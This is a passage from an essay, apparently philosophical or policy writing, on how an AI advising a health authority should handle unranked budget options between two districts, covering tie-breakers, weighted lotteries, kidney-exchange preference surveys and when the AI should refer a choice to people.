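However, feedback alone does not decide between plans. If both districts object to the plan that harms them, somebody still has to act on one set of objections, and the better-organized district may send more of them. Dobbe and colleagues offer a conceptual framework but no trial of it, so it is still unclear whether feedback channels would favor the group that objects most. Their argument still counts against letting a designer fix the weight in advance and call it a technical setting.

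### How language models handle value trade-offs

Wang accepts that the most advanced language models will probably describe a hard choice as hard and explain which option is better in which respect, and criticizes Chang and Goodman for not addressing this. But Wang doesn't think such answers show that the models recognize unranked options. Economists who test whether a model's choices are rational assume that it either prefers one option or is indifferent. Researchers who give models moral dilemmas record which value the model's choice favors. Neither kind of study distinguishes an unranked pair from an equal one. A model's probabilities don't either, because an even split between two answers can come from ignorance or from the options being equal.

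Wang also argues that a language model isn't really choosing, since it only plays the role of someone who chooses. But if the authority connects the model's output to its payment system, the north gets the money either way, so the distinction matters little to the south.

The authority can find out which weight a model's answers imply. It can ask the model to compare North with South many times, changing the order of the plans and swapping the districts' names. If the answers follow the order or the names, they have nothing to do with the gains. If the model steadily recommends North, the authority can raise the south's gain under the South plan, leaving the north's gain there at 2, until the recommendation changes. Call the south's gain at that point *s*. A chooser who adds up weighted gains switches when

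*w* = (*s* − 2) / (*s* + 6).

A model that switches at *s* = 14 acts as if *w* were 0.6. One that still recommends North at *s* = 21 gives the north more weight than anyone has been able to defend, because the improved South plan is then better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. The authority can learn from the test what weight it would impose on the two districts by following the model's advice, but not whether the model has anything like a preference.

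The same caution applies when the AI learns from people. Suppose last year's council adopted North. Its members may have thought the north deserved more weight, been unable to rank the plans and picked one, or talked themselves into a preference during the meeting. Wang notes that records of choices look the same in all three cases. An AI that took the vote as evidence that *w* exceeds 1/2 could turn an arbitrary pick into a lasting policy.

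### Repeating the same arbitrary choice

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. It becomes one, for example, when institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, in many settings. The same person may then be shut out repeatedly for no good reason.

If the clinic AI always acts as if *w* were 0.6, it will recommend North every year. After ten identical budgets, the south will have received 20 units, compared with 60 under Even and 90 under South. Each budget is defensible on its own, but people in the south can object to the ten together, and their objection is stronger if the same model also advises on bus routes and flood defenses and favors the north there too. By contrast, a council that picked arbitrarily would probably change its pick as its members changed.

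People who decide case by case also have consistent biases. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' implicit biases. Danaher does not endorse the argument, because programmers can carry their own biases into the code, but thinks careful design could reduce them. An auditor can measure an AI's bias with a test like the one above, which few councillors would agree to take. This helps only if someone runs the test and has the power to act on the result.

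### Whether residents can follow the decision

Danaher worries that under "algocracy", or government organized around algorithms, people will no longer understand the decisions that bind them. Danaher argues that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. In Danaher's example, an algorithm in an Amazon warehouse puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. For a public decision, Danaher says, citizens must be able to examine the factors that produced the result, not just know its general purpose.

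The clinic's shortlist passes this test. Anyone who can multiply can check why Old is out and at which weights North wins. If a language model then selects one of the three, residents can follow every step except that final choice, which decides who loses. The model can give a reason if asked, but residents can't know whether that reason produced the selection.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads officials to violate the public's rights or their own obligations to the public, and an algorithm doesn't seem to have such obligations. Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms, and that critics need new grounds for calling algorithmic rule illegitimate. This is a fair objection to treating the AI as an official. But people at the health authority decided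 to use the AI, and they still owe residents an explanation of the budget, which they can't give if nobody can explain the AI's selection.

Susienka argues in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that when an institution sends someone to prison for life or denies them coverage for a life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision-maker who is accountable and who also appreciates what is at stake for them. This is in tension with Danaher's suggestion that we should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility. The gap spares the person who would have decided, but it leaves the people affected with no one who answers to them. Susienka's point has less force for a budget that affects thousands of patients slightly than for a single denied treatment, but the budget will lead to some of those denials.

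### Human review and the law

Having an official approve the AI's selection probably wouldn't fix these problems. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against adding a human to a process simply to make up for what an algorithm can't do. The law rarely takes into account that people and machines together behave differently from either alone. An official who sees only "North: recommended" and a box to tick will probably tick it without making any judgment about the weight, and residents may wrongly believe that somebody considered their case.

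European law limits automated decisions but does not clearly cover the clinic budget. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The article protects individuals whose data a system processes. Dividing money between two districts is probably not a decision about any identifiable person, but using the AI to decide which patients get treatment would be.

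Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The act's high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential services, including healthcare. A tool that compares regional budgets doesn't obviously belong on that list. Even where Article 14 applies, it requires that people be able to override the AI but doesn't specify who should choose between options that the evidence leaves open.

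### When the AI may choose

In some cases, the AI should still make the choice itself. Suppose the authority has adopted the Even plan and has one spare nurse each morning, whom it can send to either district. On many days, the AI will find that neither posting is better at every admissible weight. Convening a panel would take longer than the nurse's shift, so the AI should choose the district.

| Condition | Posting a spare nurse | Setting the clinic budget |
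|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | One day's staffing | 8 units for the north against 7 for the south |
| Reversible | The next posting can go the other way | Money can move next year, but missed treatment can't be made up |
| Explicit delegation | A standing order covers unranked days | The council asked only for advice |
| Record | A log of postings and of the options left open | The AI can easily provide one |
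| Appeal | A manager can reassign the nurse by phone | Patients need an answer before the money is gone |

Repetition can undermine the first two conditions. Each posting is minor and would look harmless in the log, but a year of postings to the north would be significant. The record therefore has to show running totals for each district, and the standing order should set the total that triggers a review.

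Emergencies are the main exception to the requirement of low stakes. If an outbreak forces the AI to send the only available ambulance to one of two districts within minutes, waiting for a council to decide could be worse for both districts. Explicit delegation matters even more in emergencies, and the council should give it beforehand, after considering what the AI would do. The AI should hand control back as soon as people have time to decide.

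An appeal must also cover the choice among the remaining options. An officer who can only check the arithmetic will reject every complaint about the North plan, because the arithmetic is correct. The officer needs the power to pick a different remaining option or send the choice back to the council.

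## Fixing a tie-breaker in advance

The clinic authority could also set a tie-breaking rule before anyone draws up a plan, such as "take the remaining plan with the most equal gains". Under that rule, it would choose the Even plan this year.

Health services wrote rules of this kind for the COVID-19 pandemic. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, cite a survey of 26 US state guidelines, about half of which include tie-breakers. Proposals have favored younger patients, healthcare workers or whoever arrived first, and some called for a lottery. *Second-Order Decisions in Rights Conflicts* describes a similar proposal for courts, by Charles Barzun and Michael Gilbert, that judges who are still uncertain after weighing law and justice should adopt a separate procedure to reach a result.

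### What a fixed rule can and cannot do

Residents can work out beforehand which plan a fixed rule will pick from any set, and the budget passes on time. The rule also stops officials from using an unranked pair to hide favoritism. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, warns that if health staff may pick freely whenever two patients are unranked, prejudice can decide who gets treated. Patients in the same condition would also fare differently depending on who was on shift.

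But writing the rule can introduce favoritism, even if the rule sounds neutral. *COVID-19*, a review of schemes for rationing ventilators, notes the objection that "first come, first served" favors people with more social resources because they reach a hospital sooner.

A fixed rule also can't justify choosing one option over another when the weights don't. Herlitz argues that if two patients' needs truly have no ranking, a system that always treats one kind of need as smaller to get a clear answer builds unfairness into the institution.

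The authority could instead keep its present arrangement whenever the weights leave several options open, but here that would mean keeping Old, which the weights have already ruled out.

### Levi's secondary criteria

The philosopher Isaac Levi made second criteria a regular part of decision theory. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he denies that a person always has one overall ranking of their values, and holds that a rational act need only be admissible, not optimal. As with E-admissibility, an option is admissible if it comes first on at least one ranking the chooser still takes seriously, so North, Even and South are all admissible.

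If several options are admissible, the chooser may apply a secondary criterion to them, but it can't bring back an option that the main values rejected. One such criterion is security, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes. If the authority takes the worst outcome to mean the smaller of the two districts' gains, North and South each score 2 and Even scores 6, so Even wins.

On Levi's account, people often have to act before they have balanced their values, and the secondary criterion helps them choose anyway. The authority can therefore use the criterion without having settled how much the north deserves.

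### When a second criterion contradicts itself

Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, calls methods like this two-step models and shows that they risk violating Basic Contraction Consistency. Roughly, this principle requires that if you choose an option from a list, you should still choose it after other options are removed.

The equal-gains rule can break this principle. Suppose the authority fails to lease a building that Even and Mixed both need, which leaves North, South and Old. North beats Old at every admissible weight, so Old is ruled out. South's two gains differ by 7 units and North's by 8, so the rule selects South.

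Now suppose North becomes unavailable as well. South and Old are unranked, and Old's gains differ by only 1 unit, so the rule selects Old. The authority switches from South to Old because it lost a plan it wasn't going to use. Anyone who wanted to keep Old could exploit this by getting North withdrawn.

The three plans form a cycle when compared two at a time. North beats Old on the weights, Old beats South on equality, and South beats North on equality. Herlitz's 2016 paper gives a medical example of such a cycle. Anna has a spinal injury that doctors can cure, and Ben has severe schizophrenia that they can only ease. Charles has the same injury as Anna and a bruised shoulder, so his need is slightly greater than hers, but neither of them is ranked against Ben on need. If total well-being is the second criterion, Anna's many friends put her ahead of Ben, and Ben's large family puts him ahead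 of Charles, who is a loner. Charles is ahead of Anna on need, which completes the cycle.

Herlitz proposes restricting what can serve as a second criterion. He models the restriction on supervaluationism, the theory of vagueness that Broome uses for "better than". On that theory, we may make the word "bald" precise in many ways, but no acceptable way counts a man with a full head of hair as bald. Similarly, a second criterion should never rank a plan above one that beats it at every admissible weight. The equal-gains rule fails this test because it ranks Old above North.

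A criterion that passes the test and ranks every pair of plans in a consistent order can't produce the contradiction. The plan it ranks first on the full list is never dominated, so removing the dominated plans only takes away plans lower in the same ranking and leaves that plan first.

### Whether the second criterion is a hidden weight

The simplest way to pass Herlitz's test is to rank the plans by their scores at one weight within the range, such as 0.5. But this tie-breaker amounts to choosing a weight, and the authority still has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.6.

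Another rule that passes is to find each plan's lowest score in the range and choose the plan whose lowest score is highest. The result depends on an easily overlooked convention for scaling the weights, even though the rule seems to treat all the admissible weights alike. The clinic's weights add up to 1, but an engineer could just as well fix one district's weight at 1 and vary the other's over the same range of ratios.

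| How the weights are scaled | North's lowest score | Even's lowest score | South's lowest score | The rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up to 1 | 5.2 | 6 | 4.1 | Even |
| South's weight is fixed at 1 | 8.7 | 10 | 10.3 | South |
| North's weight is fixed at 1 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 5.9 | North |

All three scalings rank the plans in the same order at any given ratio of weights. But when the south's weight is fixed at 1, every plan scores lowest at the bottom of the range, so the rule picks the plan that wins at *w* = 0.4. When the north's weight is fixed at 1, it picks the plan that wins at *w* = 0.7. Whoever sets the rule is therefore also choosing a weight, and may not have noticed.

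The equal-gains rule does better here. It needs an exchange rate because it compares northern units with southern ones, but Even has the smallest gap as long as a northern unit is worth between 1/2 and 15/8 of a southern one. The thin survey's range, from 2/3 to 4/3, is well within those limits, so people who disagree about the rate within that range would still get the same answer.

The rule isn't equivalent to a fixed weight over time either. If next year's plans offer gains of (10, 2) and (3, 7), the rule selects (3, 7), which is better only if *w* is below 5/12 (about 0.42). This year it selected Even, which is best only if *w* is between about 0.43 and 0.5, so no single weight explains both choices. The rule adds a value, equality, that the original comparison left out.

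An authority can run both checks on any proposed tie-breaker. If rescaling the weights or moving the exchange rate within its disputed range changes the selection, adopting the rule settles the dispute it was meant to avoid.

### Why a value would count only in ties

If equality matters enough to justify leaving the south 3 units worse off, it is odd that the AI gave it no weight when scoring the plans. Jølstad and Gustavsson raise this objection to a proposal by the ethicist V. Thornton about liver transplants. Thornton would compare patients by medical need and waiting time, and use personal responsibility for the illness only to break ties. Jølstad and Gustavsson ask why responsibility, if it matters at all, should matter only then. They would give it a small weight in the main comparison.

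To try this with equality in the clinic example, suppose each unit of difference between the two districts' gains lowers a plan's score by a quarter of a point. North's score at *w* = 0.7 falls from 7.6 to 5.6, and South's score at *w* = 0.4 falls from 6.2 to 4.45. Even has no gap and stays at 6, which makes it the best plan at every weight, so the authority doesn't need a tie-breaker. If each unit lowers the score by only 0.02 points, North, Even and South are each still best at some weight. But if equality were the tie-breaker, this slight concern for it would decide the whole budget. Jølstad and Gustavsson object that a value that supposedly matters very little then makes all the difference whenever there is a tie.

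A defender could say that nobody knows how much equality is worth, so using it only to break ties limits the damage from a wrong estimate. Jølstad and Gustavsson reply that leaving a real value out of the main comparison also misallocates resources. Their reply is convincing when the main comparison leaves many options open, because equality is then used in more than rare cases.

*Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* warns that using public opinion as the tie-breaker could also lead to double counting, since public values may already have helped to produce the tie. In the clinic, people's moral views helped to set the range of weights, so a poll to break the tie would count those views again.

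### Drawing lots

Jølstad and Gustavsson want lotteries to settle ties, because tied options are morally equal and a lottery treats them as equal. The clinic plans are unranked rather than equal, so this argument doesn't directly apply to them. *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* raises the related concern that decision-makers often can't establish that two people's claims are equally strong.

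John Broome's defense of lotteries applies even when people's claims are not exactly equal. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on his 1990 theory of fairness, in which a claim is something a person is owed for reasons of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney and a hospital gives it to one of them without a lottery, the hospital overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", a real chance at the kidney. Broome argues that if equal claims require equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. Chances should therefore be proportional to the strength of people's claims.

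Jain and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Each person's chance of winning the next place is *c*/*C*, where *c* is the strength of that person's claim and *C* is the total strength of all the claims still in the draw. The organizers then remove the winner, recalculate the chances and draw again until no places are left.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. In Jain and colleagues' version, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney, and the kidney goes to another patient whose chance is 1%. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and allocates the rest by lot among people near the cut-off.

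Their additional reason, which Broome didn't need, is that predictions of people's claims contain errors. Random draws keep institutions that share a model from all making the same mistakes about the same people. In one simulation with places for a quarter of the applicants, the partial lottery lowered the expected success rate of those selected by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

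Drawing lots also reduced accuracy only slightly with real data on unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Picking the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and drawing lots near the cut-off for half of the places reduced this figure by 0.8%.

This is good evidence for drawing lots when many people compete for places that can't be split and their scores are close. The clinic authority might use such a lottery for the last places in a treatment program. But a budget can be split between the two districts, and the Even plan does so.

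### A fair lottery that is worse than the Even plan

Suppose the authority gives North, Even and South one chance in three each. The north's expected gain is (10 + 6 + 2)/3 = 6, and the south's is (2 + 6 + 9)/3, or about 5.67. The Even plan gives both districts 6 for certain, which is equal for the north and better for the south. The fair lottery is therefore dominated, even though none of the three plans is. The Even plan's score is higher than the lottery's by (1 − *w*)/3, which is 0.2 at the bottom of the range and 0.1 at the top.

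Like the earlier comparison with Mixed, this one values a gamble at its average outcome. But here a dislike of risk only strengthens the case for Even, because Even's outcome is certain.

As long as North and South have equal chances, the lottery is worse than Even at every weight, whatever Even's own chance is, unless Even is certain to win. To avoid this, the authority would have to make North's chance more than 19/16 times South's, or South's more than four times North's. It would then have to justify the unequal odds, and the obvious justification would rely on the weights in dispute.

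Giving each submitted plan an equal chance can also favor one district over another. If northern officials submit two nearly identical versions of the North plan, its total chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the expected gains become 7 for the north and 4.75 for the south.

Someone might still defend the lottery as fair. Under Even, neither district has any chance of getting its favorite plan, whereas the lottery gives each district one chance in three. If people care about how a decision is made, as Sen says they can, they may value the chance itself.

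However, a chance of getting a good is only a substitute for getting it, and Even gives both districts a substantial gain. Broome's theory doesn't clearly favor the lottery either. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that fairness in this theory is purely relative, so an authority would treat people with equal claims fairly even if it gave them all nothing. Fairness in this sense must therefore be weighed against how much good people get. Equal chances don't justify the lottery while Even is available, because the lottery gives the south a third of a unit less on average and leaves the districts with less equal gains in two of its three outcomes.

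They could justify a coin toss if only North and South were available. The expected gains would be 6 and 5.5, and the coin toss would score halfway between the two plans at every weight, so neither plan would dominate it. The losing district would still deserve an explanation. Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that equal chances beforehand are not enough, and that the result must also be one that could easily have gone the other way. A public draw can meet this condition, but a language model's arbitrary pick may not.

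Jølstad and Gustavsson admit that many people dislike lotteries for serious matters, and that health workers may find it distressing to decide about a patient by flipping a coin. An authority that plans to use a lottery should find out beforehand whether residents will accept the result.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

The most detailed trial of a tie-breaker based on people's values comes from kidney exchange. Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. An exchange lets these pairs trade donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets are equally large. For example, a type A patient with a type B donor can trade with either of two pairs that each have a type B patient and a type A donor, but not with both. Details of the software then determine which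 pair gets the trade.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgments to decide such cases. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, although the researchers had used it as an example, which probably raised its count. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, received 53 in favor and 5 against, and general health received 44 and 9. Having dependents was fourth, far behind these, so the team kept only the top three.

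Another 289 people then chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These traits combine into eight profiles, which form 28 pairs. Every participant judged every pair, for a total of 8,092 choices, and half of the participants saw the two patients in reverse order.

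The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If two profiles have scores *p* and *q*, the chance that a participant picks the first is *p*/(*p* + *q*). Participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that profile's comparisons, and it got a score of 1. The next profile, which differed only in having skin cancer, scored 0.236. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer was chosen in 6.4% of comparisons and scored 0.003.

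The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the profiles. It then chooses the set of that many transplants with the highest total score. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because the survey never asked people to compare different numbers of patients, such as two with the top profile against three with a lower one.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs overall, both with and without the tie-breaker. Every profile had roughly the same chance of a match without the tie-breaker, but with it, the algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost the whole effect was on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

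Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order. The results barely changed, so the order of the profiles matters much more than the size of the gaps between their scores. A profile that people only slightly prefer can therefore get about as much advantage as one they strongly prefer.

This tie-breaker nearly doubled some patients' chances relative to others, even though it never accepts a smaller set of trades in order to favor someone. It has this much influence because the main criterion counts every transplant as equally valuable, which leaves many options tied. Jølstad and Gustavsson make the same point about Australian pandemic guidelines that put many patients in a single "high priority" group and leave tie-breakers to decide among them.

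Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, and a real process would need patients, donors and surgeons, as well as expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

### What people mean when they would flip a coin

The participants in that survey had to choose a patient every time. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this affects the results by asking two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin", which they did in 275 of their 930 answers.

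People who would flip a coin don't necessarily see the two patients as equal, though this is a common assumption. If they did, splitting each coin flip evenly between the patients should reproduce the forced choices, and so should discarding the coin flips. But the less popular patient got 17% of the votes when people had to choose, 23% when the researchers split the coin flips and 11% when they discarded them. Both differences from the forced choices were statistically significant.

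In one kind of question, the patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. Forcing a choice can therefore make people seem to care strongly about a difference that most would ignore.

In a larger study, with 132 people in each group and 40 comparisons per person, no single explanation for the coin flips fit everyone. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 best fit a model in which people flip when the patients seem close in value, and 22 best fit one in which they flip when both patients seem highly deserving. A neural network best fit another 30, but it didn't reveal their reasons. McElfresh and colleagues had only 20 answers per person to fit each model and 20 more to test it, so the exact shares are uncertain,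 but the evidence that not every coin flip is a judgment of equality is stronger.

These findings matter for the kidney tie-breaker because the tie-breaker gives slight and strong preferences nearly the same effect. The survey's patients differed by 40 years of age or by several drinks a day, so the top and bottom profiles would probably stay in the same positions if people could choose to flip a coin. The order of the middle profiles is more likely to change.

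*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses these dilemmas to address differences in people's preferences, which a single set of scores hides. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives the dilemmas to language models and notes that disagreement and hesitation are widespread among people, even in controlled experiments. A designer who surveys people or models to build a tie-breaker should therefore offer an "I would not choose" answer and ask for the reason.

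### Adopting and reviewing a tie-breaker

The team that builds the clinic's AI has no standing to choose a tie-breaker for the two districts. Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, argues that the tie-breaker should come from a commitment that citizens knowingly make through democratic institutions, such as a commitment to solidarity with the weak. A single person who made this commitment for everyone would be acting as a dictator. Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, also call for public deliberation when the main criteria don't settle the choice.

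This standard is demanding, and Herlitz thinks that societies currently lack such commitments. In his view, a vote in a general election doesn't count as one, because voters aren't knowingly deciding how to settle hard cases. A more modest requirement is that a body answerable to both districts debates the rule in public and adopts it before anyone knows the plans. The timing matters because anyone who has already seen this year's table knows that a rule favoring equal gains would select Even.

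The authority should set a date for reviewing the rule, and review it sooner if the range of weights changes or a new kind of plan appears, since a rule that suits two districts may not work for three. It should also record how often it uses the rule to choose a plan and who gains, because a rule that favors the same district every year causes the same repeated harm as an AI that does so.

The tie-breaker could well settle many health budgets. Herlitz expects hard cases to be common in them because, once the plainly bad allocations are ruled out, many remain that are good in different ways. If the tie-breaker settles most budgets, it has become the authority's main policy, and people should debate it as one.

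The authority should also check how much the result depends on the ends of the range. If the range ran from 0.5 to 0.7, North would be optimal and the tie-breaker would not be needed. If an analyst lowered the bottom of the range to 0.49, North would still score higher across about 95% of it, but Even would be best in the rest, and the equal-gains rule would select Even. The north would lose 4 units and the south would gain 4. The authority should then suspend the rule and examine the evidence for 0.49 before it passes the budget.

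## Deciding whether a referral is worth its cost

If the clinic authority has no suitable tie-breaker and hasn't authorized the AI to choose, it can refer the three remaining plans to people. A referral takes up their time and delays the budget. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the trade-off for AI agents in general: an agent loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it stops at every possible question, but it may misread what its user wanted if it never stops.

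To judge whether a referral is worthwhile, the authority has to estimate how much the choice between the remaining plans matters, what would be lost by waiting and how much effort the referral would require from people. It should also look for a reversible step to take in the meantime.

### What to estimate before asking

The stakes are the differences between the remaining plans, which can be small even if the budget is large. North falls short of the best plan by at most 1 point, when *w* = 0.4 and South scores highest. Even can fall short by up to 1.6 points and South by up to 3.5, both when *w* = 0.7. However, the scores may not show what people stand to lose. At *w* = 1/2, North and Even both score 6, but the south gets 4 fewer units under North than under Even. The AI should therefore report each district's gains and losses as well as the scores.

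The harm from delay depends on what happens during the wait. If Old stays in force, the north loses a sixth of a unit each month and the south loses a twelfth, compared with Even. Compared with North, the north loses half a unit each month but the south gains a quarter. Southern delegates who expect North to be chosen therefore have a reason to prolong the discussion.

Effort has several parts. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one person, and charge separately for interrupting the person, for the time the person spends answering and for the time each task waits. An agent can also search for the answer itself. If *p* is the chance that the answer is on record and *α* is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

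*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

Suppose the clinic AI searches old minutes for a resolution on how much priority a sicker district deserves. Let *p*, the chance that such a resolution exists, be 1/2, and let each search have a 1/2 chance of finding it if it does. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, but if the first two fail, the third has only a 10% chance. If no council ever settled the question, *p* is zero and searching is a waste of time.

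Wang and his co-authors also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. The clinic AI could ask the council and meanwhile draw up the staff rosters that all three plans share.

A reversible interim step can avoid much of the loss from delay. *Second-Order Decisions* contrasts firm rules with small, reversible steps as strategies for making decisions easier. In the clinic case, moving from Old to Even is an unusually good interim step, because Even is the only plan that gives both districts more than Old does. The authority can make this move without taking any view of *w*, and then ask people whether to go on to North or South.

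An AI assistant can sometimes act without asking and let the user correct the result. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares this option with asking first. Correction works less well for a budget, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who went without care in the spring, and the people who lost out may not know that another plan was possible.

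### The value-of-information test

Decision theorists combine such estimates by calculating the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if the chooser learns something first. In the version by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, an AI agent asks a question only if

(expected score of the best option after the answer) − (expected score of the best option now)

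is greater than the cost of asking. They tried this rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, which ignores how much a mistake would cost.

To apply the rule to the clinic, we need a probability for each weight. Suppose every value of *w* from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely. The average is then 0.55. At that weight North scores 6.4, Even scores 6 and South scores 5.15, so an AI that has to choose now would take North. If it could learn *w* first, it would take whichever plan is best at that weight.

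| If *w* lies between | Chance | Best plan | Its average score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 3/7 | 9.5% | South | 6.1 |
| 3/7 and 1/2 | 23.8% | Even | 6.0 |
| 1/2 and 0.7 | 66.7% | North | 6.8 |

The average over the three rows is about 6.54, so learning *w* is worth about 0.14 points, or about 2.2% of that average. A referral is therefore worthwhile only if delay and effort together use up less than about 2.2% of the total gain.

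The longest wait this allows depends on which plan operates in the meantime. The figures below assume that a year's gains build up evenly and that neither switching plans nor people's time costs anything.

| In force during the referral | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | 8 days |
| Old | 25 days |
| Even | 96 days |
| North | Any wait shorter than the year |

If North is in force during the wait, nothing is lost compared with adopting North permanently. But North would then be the established plan, and people would have to argue for taking services away from the north. Using Even in the meantime gives a slightly lower expected score but a more neutral starting point.

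The authority also doesn't need people to supply an exact weight, because a short referral on the right question can be worth almost as much as a long one. Suppose it only asks whether a unit of northern gain should count for at least as much as a southern one. If the answer is yes, *w* is at least 1/2 and North is best. If the answer is no, *w* averages 0.45 and Even has the highest expected score. Asking this question gives an expected score of 6.53, which is 93% of the value of knowing *w* exactly.

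### Objections to the test

The authority adopted a range because nobody could defend one weight over another, and nobody has defended treating all the weights as equally likely either. Other probabilities give very different answers. If *w* is certainly above 1/2, learning it is worth nothing, since North is best anyway. If there are two chances in three that *w* is 0.4 and one in three that it is 0.7, learning it raises the expected score from 6 to 6.67, and the referral can use up as much as 10% of the gain. (Even "equally likely" is ambiguous: spreading the probability evenly over the ratio of the weights gives a limit of 0.8% or 4.1%, depending on which district's weight is fixed.)

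The limit is at most 10% whatever probabilities are used over this range, so the test can still rule out some referrals as a way of learning *w*. With Old in force, for example, it rules out waiting more than about 16 weeks for this purpose. Below that limit, the result depends on probabilities somebody has made up.

The test also assumes that there is a weight to discover. Dong and colleagues represent the user's goals as a hidden "true" state, which makes sense for someone who wants a flight to London and hasn't mentioned their price limit. Residents of two districts may have no shared weight before they meet. If they form one during the discussion, 6.54 is a forecast of the chosen plan's score under the weight they adopt. They might have adopted a different weight after hearing other speakers.

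A more serious objection is that the test leaves out the value of legitimacy itself. Under the test, asking is worthwhile only if the answer might change the decision. If northern voters dominate the council and the AI can predict that the council will choose North, asking has no value, and southern residents lose their chance to be heard. But a surgeon would still have to ask a patient to choose a treatment, even if the surgeon could predict the choice with certainty.

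One response is to add a bonus for legitimacy to the value of asking. This at least makes the omission visible, but the size of the bonus would decide most cases, and it implies that enough harm from delay could always override people's right to decide. It is better to settle first who has that right. If the council has delegated this kind of choice, the test can help the AI decide whether to ask anyway. If the council hasn't, the test can only help the authority compare a short referral with a long one, except in emergencies.

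### Why methods for deferring to experts don't fit

Machine learning researchers have studied for decades when a system should hand a case to someone else. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) traces this work to the reject option, which C. K. Chow analyzed in 1970. This option lets a classifier decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for declining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

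Declining makes sense only if whoever takes over will do better. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues helped to establish, the system also takes into account how well the person does on such cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a widely used training method. As *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) restates it, the system divides its probability between the possible labels and a "defer" option, and training minimizes

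−log P(correct label) − *e* log P(defer),

where *e* is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the system for getting the answer right, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases where the expert was right. A well-trained system defers when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best guess.

The choice between North and South has no correct label. Designers could define the council's decision as correct, but then the council is never wrong and *e* is always 1. The ideal system then gives "defer" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half among the plans. No plan can be more probable than "defer", so the system refers every case, even trivial ones.

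Counting the council's time against each referral would prevent this. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), each expert has a deferral cost. But if the council is right by definition and each referral carries a penalty, the AI will decide alone whenever it can predict the council well enough. That brings back the problem of the predictable northern majority.

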